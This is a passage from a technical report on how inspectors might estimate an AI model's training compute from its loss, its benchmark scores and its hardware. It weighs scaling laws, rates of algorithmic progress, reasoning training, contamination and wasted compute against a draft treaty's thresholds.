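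Measuring on more text nearly eliminates sampling error but does not reduce these mismatches. The inspector also needs text that the developer could not have trained on, because a model that has memorised the text will have an artificially low loss. If the only version available is a chat assistant, further training may have made it worse at predicting ordinary text, which would raise the loss and lower the estimate.

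The most reliable solution is to train a set of small models on known data with a known recipe, fit a new scaling law to them, and test the disputed model on the same text. The inspector would then know the reference recipe exactly, but would still have to extrapolate from the small models to the large one.

### Estimating compute from benchmark scores

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates training compute from benchmark scores when a developer publishes too little for a direct calculation. The method doesn't require the model's weights or parameter count, so it also works for models available only over the internet. Epoch describes the procedure, a form of imputation, in its database guide and its list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

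Epoch AI collects benchmark scores for models whose training compute is known, such as Meta's Llama 3. For each benchmark, it fits a sigmoid relating score to compute, a curve that starts flat, rises, and flattens again near the maximum score. Epoch then uses the curve to convert the score of a model whose compute is unknown into a compute estimate. It repeats this for every available benchmark and takes the median of the estimates.

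Because developers get more out of the same compute each year, Epoch uses only reference models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It tests the curves by leaving out models whose compute is known and estimating that compute. When it knows something about the developer's chips or spending, it combines that with the estimate from the curves.

For example, Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute above 10²⁴ FLOP. A 5-point difference therefore corresponds to a factor of 10^(5/12), or about 2.6, in compute.

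The scores that Epoch AI published with that analysis allow a rough test. Llama 3.1-405B scored 51 per cent and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Llama 3.1-70B scored 45 per cent. A six-point difference in score corresponds to a 3.2-fold difference in compute, so the estimate for the smaller model would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, against 7.9 × 10²⁴ in Epoch's data. The earlier Llama 3-70B, for which Epoch lists the same compute as Llama 3.1-70B, scored only 38 per cent, which gives an estimate of 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The estimates for the two 70B models differ by a factor of almost four. Chance may explain part of the difference, since the standard errors are about 2 points for the newer model's score and 4 for the older one's.

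For other pairs of models, estimates based on performance rank compute in the wrong order. DBRX, released in March 2024, scored 30 per cent after training with 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, released three months later, scored 43 per cent with half the compute. An analyst would infer from the 13-point gap that DeepSeek-Coder-V2 had used 12 times as much compute as DBRX. Taking the median over many benchmarks reduces errors peculiar to one test, but not errors that affect all of them, such as those caused by a developer's generally better methods.

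The slope of 12 points may overstate the effect of compute. Larger models also tend to be newer, so some of the rise probably comes from better methods. If compute alone added only 8 points per tenfold increase, a 5-point difference would correspond to a factor of 4.2 in compute.

The benchmark cannot be used for the model with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3-8B, because its score is too close to what guessing would produce. The model, trained with 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, scored 30 per cent, with a standard error of 4 points, and guessing among four options would score 25 per cent on average. Some weaker models scored below that because they did not follow the instructions for formatting an answer.

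### Adding what is known about the hardware

One simple way to combine an estimate based on benchmark results with one based on hardware is to average them on a logarithmic scale, giving the more precise one more weight. Epoch does not prescribe a formula for this. Suppose the benchmarks give 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, probably within a factor of 5, and reports about the developer's chips give 8 × 10²⁴, probably within a factor of 3. If the errors are independent, weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance gives 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, within a factor of about 2.5.

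Sometimes the extra evidence allows only a rough check. Epoch's benchmark estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which developed the model, has said that it cost "a few $10M's" to train. At $2 an hour for an H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed, 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $50 million. That fits Amodei's remark, but so would half or nearly twice as much compute.

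### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. On the flat top of the sigmoid, a tiny difference in score corresponds to a huge difference in compute. One common form of the curve is:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−s(log₁₀C − m)))

Here p is the score, rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 1, C is the training compute, s is the steepness of the curve, and m is the value of log₁₀C at which p is one half. Solving for compute gives:

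log₁₀C = m + (1/s) × ln(p/(1 − p))

On a test with four options per question, setting s to 0.64 makes the score rise by 12 points per tenfold increase in compute at the steepest part of the curve. Near the middle, a 2-point difference in score corresponds to a factor of about 1.5 in compute. The factor is 7 between 95 and 97 per cent, and 57 between 97 and 99 per cent. At 100 per cent the formula divides by zero, and any sufficiently large amount of compute is consistent with the score. Small differences in score also correspond to large factors near the guessing level, where any sufficiently small amount of compute is consistent with the score. Faulty questions add to the uncertainty. If the answer key has three errors in a hundred questions, a model that answers every question correctly scores only 97 per cent, so the score can't distinguish between models near the top of the curve.

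By 2026 this had happened to many of the tests that analysts once relied on. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Greg Burnham wrote a newsletter in May titled "RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks". He argued that new tests would have to give up at least one of four properties: being text-only, being quick, being easy to grade, and covering things that human experts still do better.

Analysts now combine many benchmarks into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, all fitted jointly to 1,324 results. A hard benchmark can separate two strong models that both get nearly full marks on an easy one. Results from models tested on both benchmarks place the two on the same scale, so analysts can also compare models that have no benchmark in common.

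Epoch maintains an updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, and excludes any model with fewer than four scores, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch rescales each benchmark to remove the effect of guessing and known errors in the answers. For example, Epoch estimated that 43 per cent of the problems were faulty in the three easier tiers of the first version of FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems, so it treats a score of 57 per cent on those tiers as perfect.

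The index measures capability, but the analyst must still convert capability into compute. Ho and colleagues model capability as k times the natural logarithm of compute, plus a constant for the quality of the developer's methods. They estimated k from three generations of Llama models and got 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12. The choice of k greatly affects the compute estimate when the capability gap is large. On their scale, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. If methods had stayed the same, that gap would correspond to 16 times as much compute with a k of 0.20, and over 100 times with a k of 0.12.

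Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's. GPT-5 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and some of its lead comes from the compute it uses to do so. For this reason, Epoch doesn't estimate the training compute of reasoning models from benchmarks. The index has the same problem because it takes each model's best score across settings, including how long the model may think. An inspector who wanted to use it would have to rerun the tests with thinking switched off, where possible, and compare the results only with those of reference models tested the same way.

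### How accurate the imputed figures are

Epoch AI tested its method on models whose compute it could calculate directly. The last three rows of the table come from a test in which it left out the whole Llama 3 family at once. Epoch AI identifies the models in these rows only by their compute, which matches the sizes given here.

| Model left out | Actual FLOP | Estimated FLOP | Estimate ÷ actual |
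|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
| Llama 3-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 |
| Llama 3-8B (family left out) | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 0.5 |
| Llama 3-70B (family left out) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 |
| Llama 3-405B (family left out) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 |

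Epoch puts the average error at a factor of 2.2, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Five of the seven estimates are too high. The worst, for a DeepSeek model, is 4.6 times the actual compute, so an inspector who treated it as a lower bound would have wrongly concluded that DeepSeek used at least that much.

The estimates also depend on which models are used as references. The estimate for the 405-billion-parameter Llama model was 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the references included the smaller Llama models, and 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP when they did not. Seven estimates for six models are a small sample. All six models have openly released weights and come from three developers, so the errors could be larger for a secret model made by unfamiliar methods.

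Epoch AI's database has three confidence grades, each defined as a 90 per cent interval around the estimate. The interval extends a factor of 3 in either direction for "confident", 10 for "likely" and about 31 for "speculative". For an estimate of 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, the "confident" interval runs from 2.4 × 10²³ to 2.2 × 10²⁴, and the "speculative" interval from 2.3 × 10²² to 2.2 × 10²⁵. Even if the grades are accurate, one true value in ten should fall outside its interval.

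In a study of how fast Chinese developers were increasing their training compute, Epoch AI imputed compute figures for 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It kept these figures out of its main dataset because they were more speculative than most of its estimates. Adding them made no noticeable difference to the study's results. This gives some support to the trend but little evidence that any one of the 11 figures is accurate, because errors in individual estimates can average out across dozens of models. Epoch also advises against using imputed figures to study how benchmark scores depend on compute, since the analyst would only recover the curve used to produce them.

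Hardware estimates for GPT-4.5 allow a partial check of this method. Epoch AI's list gives the model 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, apparently from benchmarks. In a separate estimate of OpenAI's spending, Epoch estimated that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. If the chips ran at 30 to 50 per cent of their peak speed, the total was between 9 × 10²⁵ and 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the true figure may be 1.4 to 11 times the one listed. The hardware figures are also estimates, not disclosures by OpenAI, but they suggest that the method's errors go in both directions. An analyst therefore can't turn an imputed figure into a bound by applying a standard correction.

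### A central estimate

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) defines a model's "f-equivalent FLOPs" as the compute that a chosen family of models, f, would need to match it. These methods estimate that quantity. In the worked example, a developer using the 2022 recipe would need 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to reach a loss of 1.9485 with 8 billion parameters. The actual run used that much compute only if the real developer was exactly as efficient as one using that recipe.

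The range from 3.4 × 10²³ to 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP does not bound the compute the developer actually used, because it allows only for error in measuring the loss and assumes that everything else, including the recipe, is right. A developer with better data could have reached the same loss with less than 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP, and a careless one could have used more than 1.9 × 10²⁴. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which prohibits training above 10²⁴ FLOP, the inspector could not determine whether this developer had complied.

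Epoch lists 33 models that it believes took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and another 22 that it thinks are below that level but can't confidently rule out. To get a lower bound, an inspector would have to assume the developer used the most efficient training recipe it could have, rather than a typical one.

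## Choosing how efficient to assume the developer was

A scaling law run backwards gives the compute that the reference recipe would have needed to produce the model. If the developer's methods were g times as efficient as that recipe, the estimate is g times the compute actually used. The last section's estimate for a model with 8 billion parameters was 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, but a developer three times as efficient as the reference recipe would have needed only 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

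To get a lower bound, an inspector has to divide the estimate by the largest g the developer could have achieved, which is equivalent to choosing a reference recipe at least as efficient as any the developer could have had. Dividing by a typical g improves the best guess but doesn't give a lower bound. The inspector should also state that the bound holds only if the developer was no more than g times as efficient as the reference.

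It can help to first work out how large g would have to be for the developer to be innocent. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, monitoring begins at 10²² FLOP. The run in the example could have stayed below that only if the developer was more than 72 times as efficient as the reference.

### How fast training methods improve

Most of the evidence about g comes from research on how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same performance. The best-known figure, a roughly threefold reduction a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper collects results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on two old text benchmarks, and fits a scaling law in which each parameter and token counts for more every year. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months (95 per cent confidence interval 5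 to 14 months).

That figure is now dated, since the data stop in 2023 and cover only pretraining. It still influences policy documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year and attributes it to a 2024 study. Dario Amodei's guess in 2025 was similar, about 4 times a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025, Ho and colleagues got a higher figure from benchmark scores. In their formula from the last section, the term for the quality of the developer's methods rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The average value of k, which measures how much capability rises with compute, was 0.168, so the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The estimate of this factor ranges from 1 to 50, mostly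 because k is so uncertain. Estimating k from only the Llama 2 models gives a factor of 4, and using only Llama 3.1 gives 20.

The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 analysis by Aaron Scher for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher also worked on the draft treaty. For each level of a composite benchmark score, he found the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and drew a line through them. The median fall in compute across the levels was 16-fold a year, and the mean, using his subjective weights, was about 60-fold.

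Readers raised several objections to the analysis. The rates for individual levels range from about 2 to 30,000 times a year, which suggests that the method is unreliable. The first model to reach a level may have been wasteful, which would make the next ones look like rapid progress. When Scher excluded two suspected cases, Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, the weighted mean fell to 44 while the median stayed at 16. Later models are also more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks, and they often reason at length before answering. The main critic still agreed that threefold was too low for this kind of catching up, and forecast a roughly 13-fold fall over the following year.

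In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review from February 2026, Anson Ho estimates that efficiency improves by a factor of about 10 a year when counting all training compute, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. He adds that this is a guess and that he might give a different one on another day.

The table applies these rates to the example, supposing that the reference recipe was one year older than the developer's.

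| Estimate | Gain per year | Stated range | FLOP at the central gain | FLOP across the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.8 to 5.3 | 2.4 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10²³ to 4.0 × 10²³ |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 1 to 50 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10²² to 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10 | 2 to 50 | 7.2 × 10²² | 1.4 × 10²² to 3.6 × 10²³ |
| MIRI, median | 16 | none | 4.5 × 10²² | none |
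| MIRI, Scher's overall guess | 20 | 2 to 200 | 3.6 × 10²² | 3.6 × 10²¹ to 3.6 × 10²³ |
| MIRI, weighted mean | 60 | none | 1.2 × 10²² | none |

With every central figure, the run stays above the treaty's monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP, though only just with a 60-fold gain. A 200-fold gain would put it below. A developer's actual gain could also fall outside the ranges, because they are statistical intervals or personal judgements about a typical rate, and one developer can be better than typical.

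An old reference makes the problem much worse because efficiency gains compound. The scaling law in the example dates from 2022, so for a model trained in 2026, even threefold progress a year gives a g of 81, enough to clear the developer of crossing 10²² FLOP. At sixfold a year, g would be about 1,300.

Dividing by g can also give too high a lower bound when the inspector knows the model's size. Suppose methods improve threefold, and half of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) comes from better use of parameters and half from better use of data. The model's 8 billion parameters are then as effective as 13.9 billion were before, so the loss due to limited size falls from 0.1745 to 0.145 nats. The loss due to limited training can therefore be larger, and the developer can reach the same total loss with 2.9 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. The run takes 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which is about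 a fifth of the original estimate, not the third that dividing by g gives. The fraction would be exactly a third if the whole gain came from better use of data, and about a sixth if it all came from better use of parameters. A careful inspector would put the improved N and D into the scaling law and solve it again.

### Why the rates differ

The estimates differ partly because the researchers measured different things. The threefold rate is based on how well pretrained models predict text, while the higher rates are based on benchmark scores, which also reflect training after pretraining. Scher's figures describe how quickly anyone can match an existing model with less compute, which is easier when they can query and copy that model.

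Catch-up figures already include some of the saving from distillation. Scher left distilled models in his data. In their main analysis, Ho and colleagues dropped the models they knew to be distilled, but developers often don't disclose distillation, so some probably remained. Putting the known ones back changed the rate only from 6 to 5 times a year, partly because it also added another family of models for estimating k. An inspector who divides by a catch-up rate and then makes a full separate allowance for distillation will count some of the same saving twice. This is an error in a best guess, but it only loosens a lower bound. The saving also applies only to run compute, since the teacher's training still counts toward the lineage.

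Some methods save more compute in larger runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain a 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study had implied for 2012 to 2023. They removed modern improvements from a small transformer, separately and together, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most saved less than a factor of two each. Multiplying the separate savings gave a predicted 21.7-fold gain over an LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

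However, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. Extrapolating to the compute typical of notable models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 3,360-fold efficiency gain. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla rule for balancing parameters and data contributed a further factor of 3.7. That leaves a factor of about 2.6 for everything else they counted. If the inspector's reference recipe is already a transformer trained by the Chinchilla rule, the developer cannot make those two gains over it, so historical rates may overstate g.

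This is weak support for a small g, though. The models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude of compute. The total also leaves out better data and post-training. Anson Ho thinks better data explains much of the measured progress, so a developer with an unusually good private dataset could still have a large advantage. Scale dependence can also mislead an inspector who obtains the developer's code and tests it on small models, because the test may show a modest saving even if the saving in the full-sized run was much larger.

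Developers also differ in efficiency at any given time. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute, according to Ho and colleagues. A month of progress in methods would not explain that gap. An inspector who used Grok 4 as the reference for GPT-5 would have overestimated GPT-5's compute by a factor of about five, even though Grok 4 was only about a month old. The reference for a lower bound should therefore be the most efficient model known, not just a recent one.

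### Reasoning training

Reasoning training, the kind of reinforcement learning that produced DeepSeek-R1, can raise benchmark scores far more than pretraining with the same compute would. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48 per cent on GPQA Diamond, the science test from the last section, and 50 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems. The reasoning model o1 scored 77 and 95 per cent. Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind think o1's extra training took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o.

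In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg converted such jumps into equivalent increases in pretraining compute. They fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, it would have needed about 9 times as much. Similar comparisons between two of Anthropic's Claude models gave estimates between 1 and 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10.

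For an inspector, that is an overestimate of about the same size. If Epoch's speculative figure of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for o1 is right, the model is well under California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Working back from its GPQA score would give about 3.6 × 10²⁶, which is over the threshold.

Ho and Berg warn that these numbers are very uncertain. OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 started from GPT-4o, there are few models to compare, and some may have seen the test questions in training. The curve also mixes the effect of compute with that of better pretraining methods, which could make the gain from reasoning look too small.

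DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a clearer case because DeepSeek disclosed its base model. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 10 to 71 per cent over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Those steps increased training compute by only 20 per cent, according to an estimate by researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind that is probably too high.

Measuring the base model's loss on ordinary text avoids most of this distortion. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, 2025) point out that pretraining loss reflects gains from extra reasoning only indirectly. An estimate based on this loss covers pretraining compute alone, so it suits a lower bound, because reasoning training can only add to the total. The bound may be far below the true figure, though, because compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months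 in 2025 and could come to exceed pretraining compute.

If the inspector has only the finished reasoning model, the choice of benchmark matters. Ho and Berg found almost no improvement from reasoning on about a tenth of the benchmarks they checked. Reasoning models had a large advantage in mathematics but little advantage at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction. If the compute estimate from mathematics tests is ten times the estimate from the other tests, reasoning training is a likely reason, though developers also specialise. Claude models, for instance, tend to be better at coding and worse at the photograph test than expected from their overall capability.

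### Thinking time and tools

A model can also score higher because it does more computing while answering, which adds nothing to its training compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens per answer with extended thinking switched on. Ho and Berg compared its scores with and without this setting and attributed roughly half of the gain to reasoning training and half to the longer answers. If the two gains multiply to a tenfold total, each is about threefold, so an estimate of training compute based on scores with thinking switched off would still be about three times too high.

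An inspector should give the disputed model and the reference models the same budget of tokens per question. The budget has to cover all attempts, because some systems write many answers in parallel and choose the most common one. An inspector who holds the weights can enforce this, but one testing a model over the internet may not see how much computing happens before the answer arrives. Even with equal budgets, the comparison isn't entirely fair, because reasoning training teaches a model to use the same number of tokens better. Ideally, some of the reference models would have similar reasoning training and known compute.

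Tools cause the same kind of error. OpenAI's o3 scored much higher when it could use them, with no extra training. The inspector can avoid this error by testing the model without web search or code execution, or by giving every reference model the same tools.

### Training on material like the test

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test questions or their answers. A developer can also train on many similar questions without using the test itself. Both raise the score, and therefore the compute estimate, above what the model's general ability would justify.

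Ho and colleagues tested how large this effect might be. They split 19 benchmarks created since 2024 into 9 on which leading laboratories had published results, and which they might therefore have trained for, and 10 on which none had. They then estimated each model's capability separately from each group. The first group gave scores 0.12 units higher on average, which corresponds to twice as much training compute if k is 0.168.

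The difference was not statistically significant, because random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large. But the test averaged over many models, so the effect could still be large for a model whose developer trained for benchmarks much more heavily than the rest.

Fresh questions, written after the developer finished training and kept private, rule out memorised answers. The inspector should give the same questions to the reference models, because the new set may be harder than the old one. If the disputed model's scores drop more than theirs, its published scores are probably inflated. A model that has practised similar questions will still have an advantage on fresh ones, so the inspector also needs tasks that developers rarely report. Tests of factual recall can help too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse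 on these than their other scores would suggest.

### Whether better methods stay secret

The case for assuming a small g is that methods spread. According to *Are open models catching up*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, when a leading laboratory moves ahead with a new technique, its rivals identify it, reverse-engineer it and close the gap. If that is right, an inspector can use a recent open model as the reference, and the developer's methods will be at most a few months ahead of it.

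Some evidence from 2026 supports this. Since January, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI. If methods become ten times more efficient each year, a four-month lag means only a 2.2-fold difference in efficiency, and even at sixty times a year the difference is 3.9-fold. In May, Amodei said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

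But these comparisons show that capabilities spread, which can happen even if the methods behind them don't. A follower may have used more compute than the leader, or trained on the leader's outputs. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of training on Claude's outputs.

Epoch AI examines how methods spread between developers. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes with several times less compute. But MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy what works. Epoch doubts that borrowed methods could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

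Reasoning training also shows that progress can come in jumps. Until its rivals caught up, OpenAI had a method that improved efficiency by perhaps a factor of ten on some benchmarks, far more than the factor of 2.2 expected from four months of steady progress. All these cases also involve companies that sell access to their models and lose staff to competitors, whereas a secret project could adopt everything published elsewhere without revealing its own methods.

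A secret project might still struggle to find better methods of its own. New ideas often work in small experiments but fail in large ones, so testing them takes a lot of compute, and most of the notable advances have come from the organisations with the most compute. A large private lead is therefore more plausible for a team from a leading laboratory than for a small group with a few hidden chips. For such a team, an inspector might allow for four months of progress at a tenfold annual rate, plus one unpublished advance as large as reasoning training, which makes g about 22. Dividing the example's estimate by g lowers it to 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. Solving the scaling law again, with the gain split evenly between parameters and data, lowers it to 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, which is still above the treaty's monitoring threshold.

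## Failed runs, waste and overtraining

A forensic estimate will be too high for an efficient developer and too low for a wasteful one. Much of the compute used to develop a model barely affects the finished model's performance, so an estimate based on performance leaves it out. This is the main argument for treating forensic estimates as lower bounds.

The size of the gap depends on whether the inspector is estimating run compute or project compute. Discarded runs add only to project compute, while inefficient training and overtraining add to both. Idle chips add to neither, although the developer still pays for them.

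### Failed runs and experiments

Before the final training run, a developer tests ideas on small models, generates data, and sometimes trains large models that it never releases. Rules differ on whether this work counts towards a legal limit, but an inspector can't see it in the final weights. If two developers carry out identical final runs, but one of them first abandoned three other runs of the same size, their models will be the same even though that developer used four times as much compute.

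Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) has the most detailed figures on this. It compares three companies' spending on R&D compute with the cost of their final training runs. Two of them, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu AI), disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the training FLOP of the models each company released, assuming that a chip cost $1.50 to $3 an hour and reached 15 to 35 per cent of its peak speed in pretraining.

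The last two columns of the table convert the shares into the ratio of all R&D operations to those in the final runs. The first of these columns assumes that the company's chip utilisation was the same for all its work, and the second assumes that utilisation for the other work was half that of the final runs.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs | Ratio, equal utilisation | Ratio, half utilisation |
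|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 | 5.7 |
| MiniMax | Oct 2024 to Sept 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 | 4.6 |

The second assumption is probably closer to the truth, though nobody has published the real utilisation. Denain and Wu warn that their shares are shares of spending, and that research tends to use chips less fully than a final run does because of debugging, failed jobs and waiting between runs.

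The shares are also rough. A single video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40 per cent of MiniMax's estimated final-run spending, and Denain and Wu estimate that it probably cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 per cent. For OpenAI, Epoch AI used investor documents seen by journalists, which gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research computing. The $1 billion was one year's portion of a research cost spread over several years for accounting purposes. Epoch assumed two years, which makes $2 billion of research spending in 2024. If the period was three years, training and research together cost $6 billion, and the final runs accounted for 8 per cent of that.

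More recent figures don't separate out the final runs. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and serving users. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that, of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026, at least $5.9 billion went to training, research and internal use, including running Claude for its own staff.

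An inspector can't multiply one model's run compute by a ratio from the table to get its project compute, because the spending also covers work on other products and on models the company hasn't released yet. A small secret project that followed a published recipe might also do so few experiments that its project compute would be close to its run compute. The figures show that project compute can be several times higher than a sound estimate of run compute, but they don't justify raising a lower bound.

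### Inefficient training

Bad settings can waste much of a run's compute. One of the most important settings is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. The model from the last two sections has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Suppose a poor learning rate raises its loss by 0.05 nats, from 1.9485 to 1.9985. Using the 2022 scaling law, the inspector would infer 2.8 trillion tokens and 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a fifth of the 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP that the developer used.

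Repeated data has a similar effect, since a model tends to learn less from each further pass over the same text. The European Commission gives the example of a model trained 164 times on 61 billion tokens. In the extreme case where the model learned nothing from repetition, the estimate would count only the first pass and come to less than a hundredth of the true compute.

Some operations have no effect on the final weights. Recomputing deleted intermediate results uses up to a third more compute and produces the same model. A developer could also calculate every update twice and discard one result, which would double the FLOP without changing the final weights. Examining the weights cannot rule this out, so the weights alone cannot give an upper bound on run compute.

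Developers can have good reasons to use methods that look wasteful. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) studied one such method, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. At each step, SAM moves the weights slightly in the direction that increases the loss, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This roughly doubles the compute needed for training. On models with 20 million to 150 million parameters, SAM gave a pretraining loss similar to or worse than the standard method's for the same number of tokens. But the models trained with SAM forgot less when Watts and colleagues trained them further on new tasks.

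If a developer used SAM throughout the example run, the run would take about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, above the draft treaty's prohibition threshold of 10²⁴. The inspector would still estimate at most 7.2 × 10²³. In practice the gap might be much smaller, because Watts and colleagues got much of the benefit by using SAM only for a final 50 billion tokens, on a model already trained on 4 trillion.

Anything that makes a model do worse on the inspector's tests than it is able to do also lowers the estimate.

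### Idle chips

A chip that is waiting for data, a repair or its next job accumulates chip-hours but performs no FLOP. Idle time therefore doesn't make an estimate based on performance too low. It causes errors only in estimates based on chip-hours, usually making them too high, because the analyst may count operations that the chips never performed.

Denain and Wu use a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for the H800. A million H800-hours then come to 5.3 × 10²³ FLOP at 15 per cent utilisation and 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 35 per cent. Only the second figure exceeds the treaty's prohibition threshold, though the chip time costs the same in both cases.

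Unlike idle time, a failed job uses compute. If a run crashes after a week, the chips have already done a week's operations. If the developer restarts from a copy saved two days before the crash, the chips must repeat two days' work.

### Why overtraining makes estimates less precise

In the Chinchilla law, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, only the last term changes when an inspector knows the number of parameters, N. Differentiating with respect to the number of tokens, D, gives:

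dL/dD = −β·B·D^(−β−1)

Compute is 6ND, so with N fixed, a given percentage error in D is the same percentage error in compute, C. Rearranging gives the size of the relative error in C for each nat of error in the loss:

|dC/C| ÷ |dL| = 1/(β·B·D^−β)

The term B·D^−β is the part of the loss due to limited training. It shrinks towards zero as D grows, so the compute error caused by a fixed error in the loss grows without limit. The table gives this compute error for a loss error of 0.01 nats in a model with 8 billion parameters, under the published 2022 coefficients and the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues.

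| Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Error in C, 2022 law | Error in C, refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 billion | 20 | 12% | 16% |
| 15 trillion | 1,875 | 43% | 87% |
| 36 trillion | 4,500 | 54% | 119% |

The formula is accurate only for very small errors. At 15 trillion tokens under the 2022 law, measuring the loss 0.01 nats too low raises the estimate by 57 per cent, and measuring it 0.01 nats too high lowers the estimate by 33 per cent. An inspector who wants a lower bound should therefore use the highest loss consistent with the measurement.

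Doubling the run from 15 to 30 trillion tokens would use another 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP and lower the loss by only 0.015 nats, less than the measurement error of 0.02 nats considered earlier.

### The least compute that reaches a given loss

An inspector who can only query a model over the internet usually doesn't know its size, N. Many combinations of size and amount of training could have produced the measured loss, so a cautious lower bound is based on the combination that needs the least compute.

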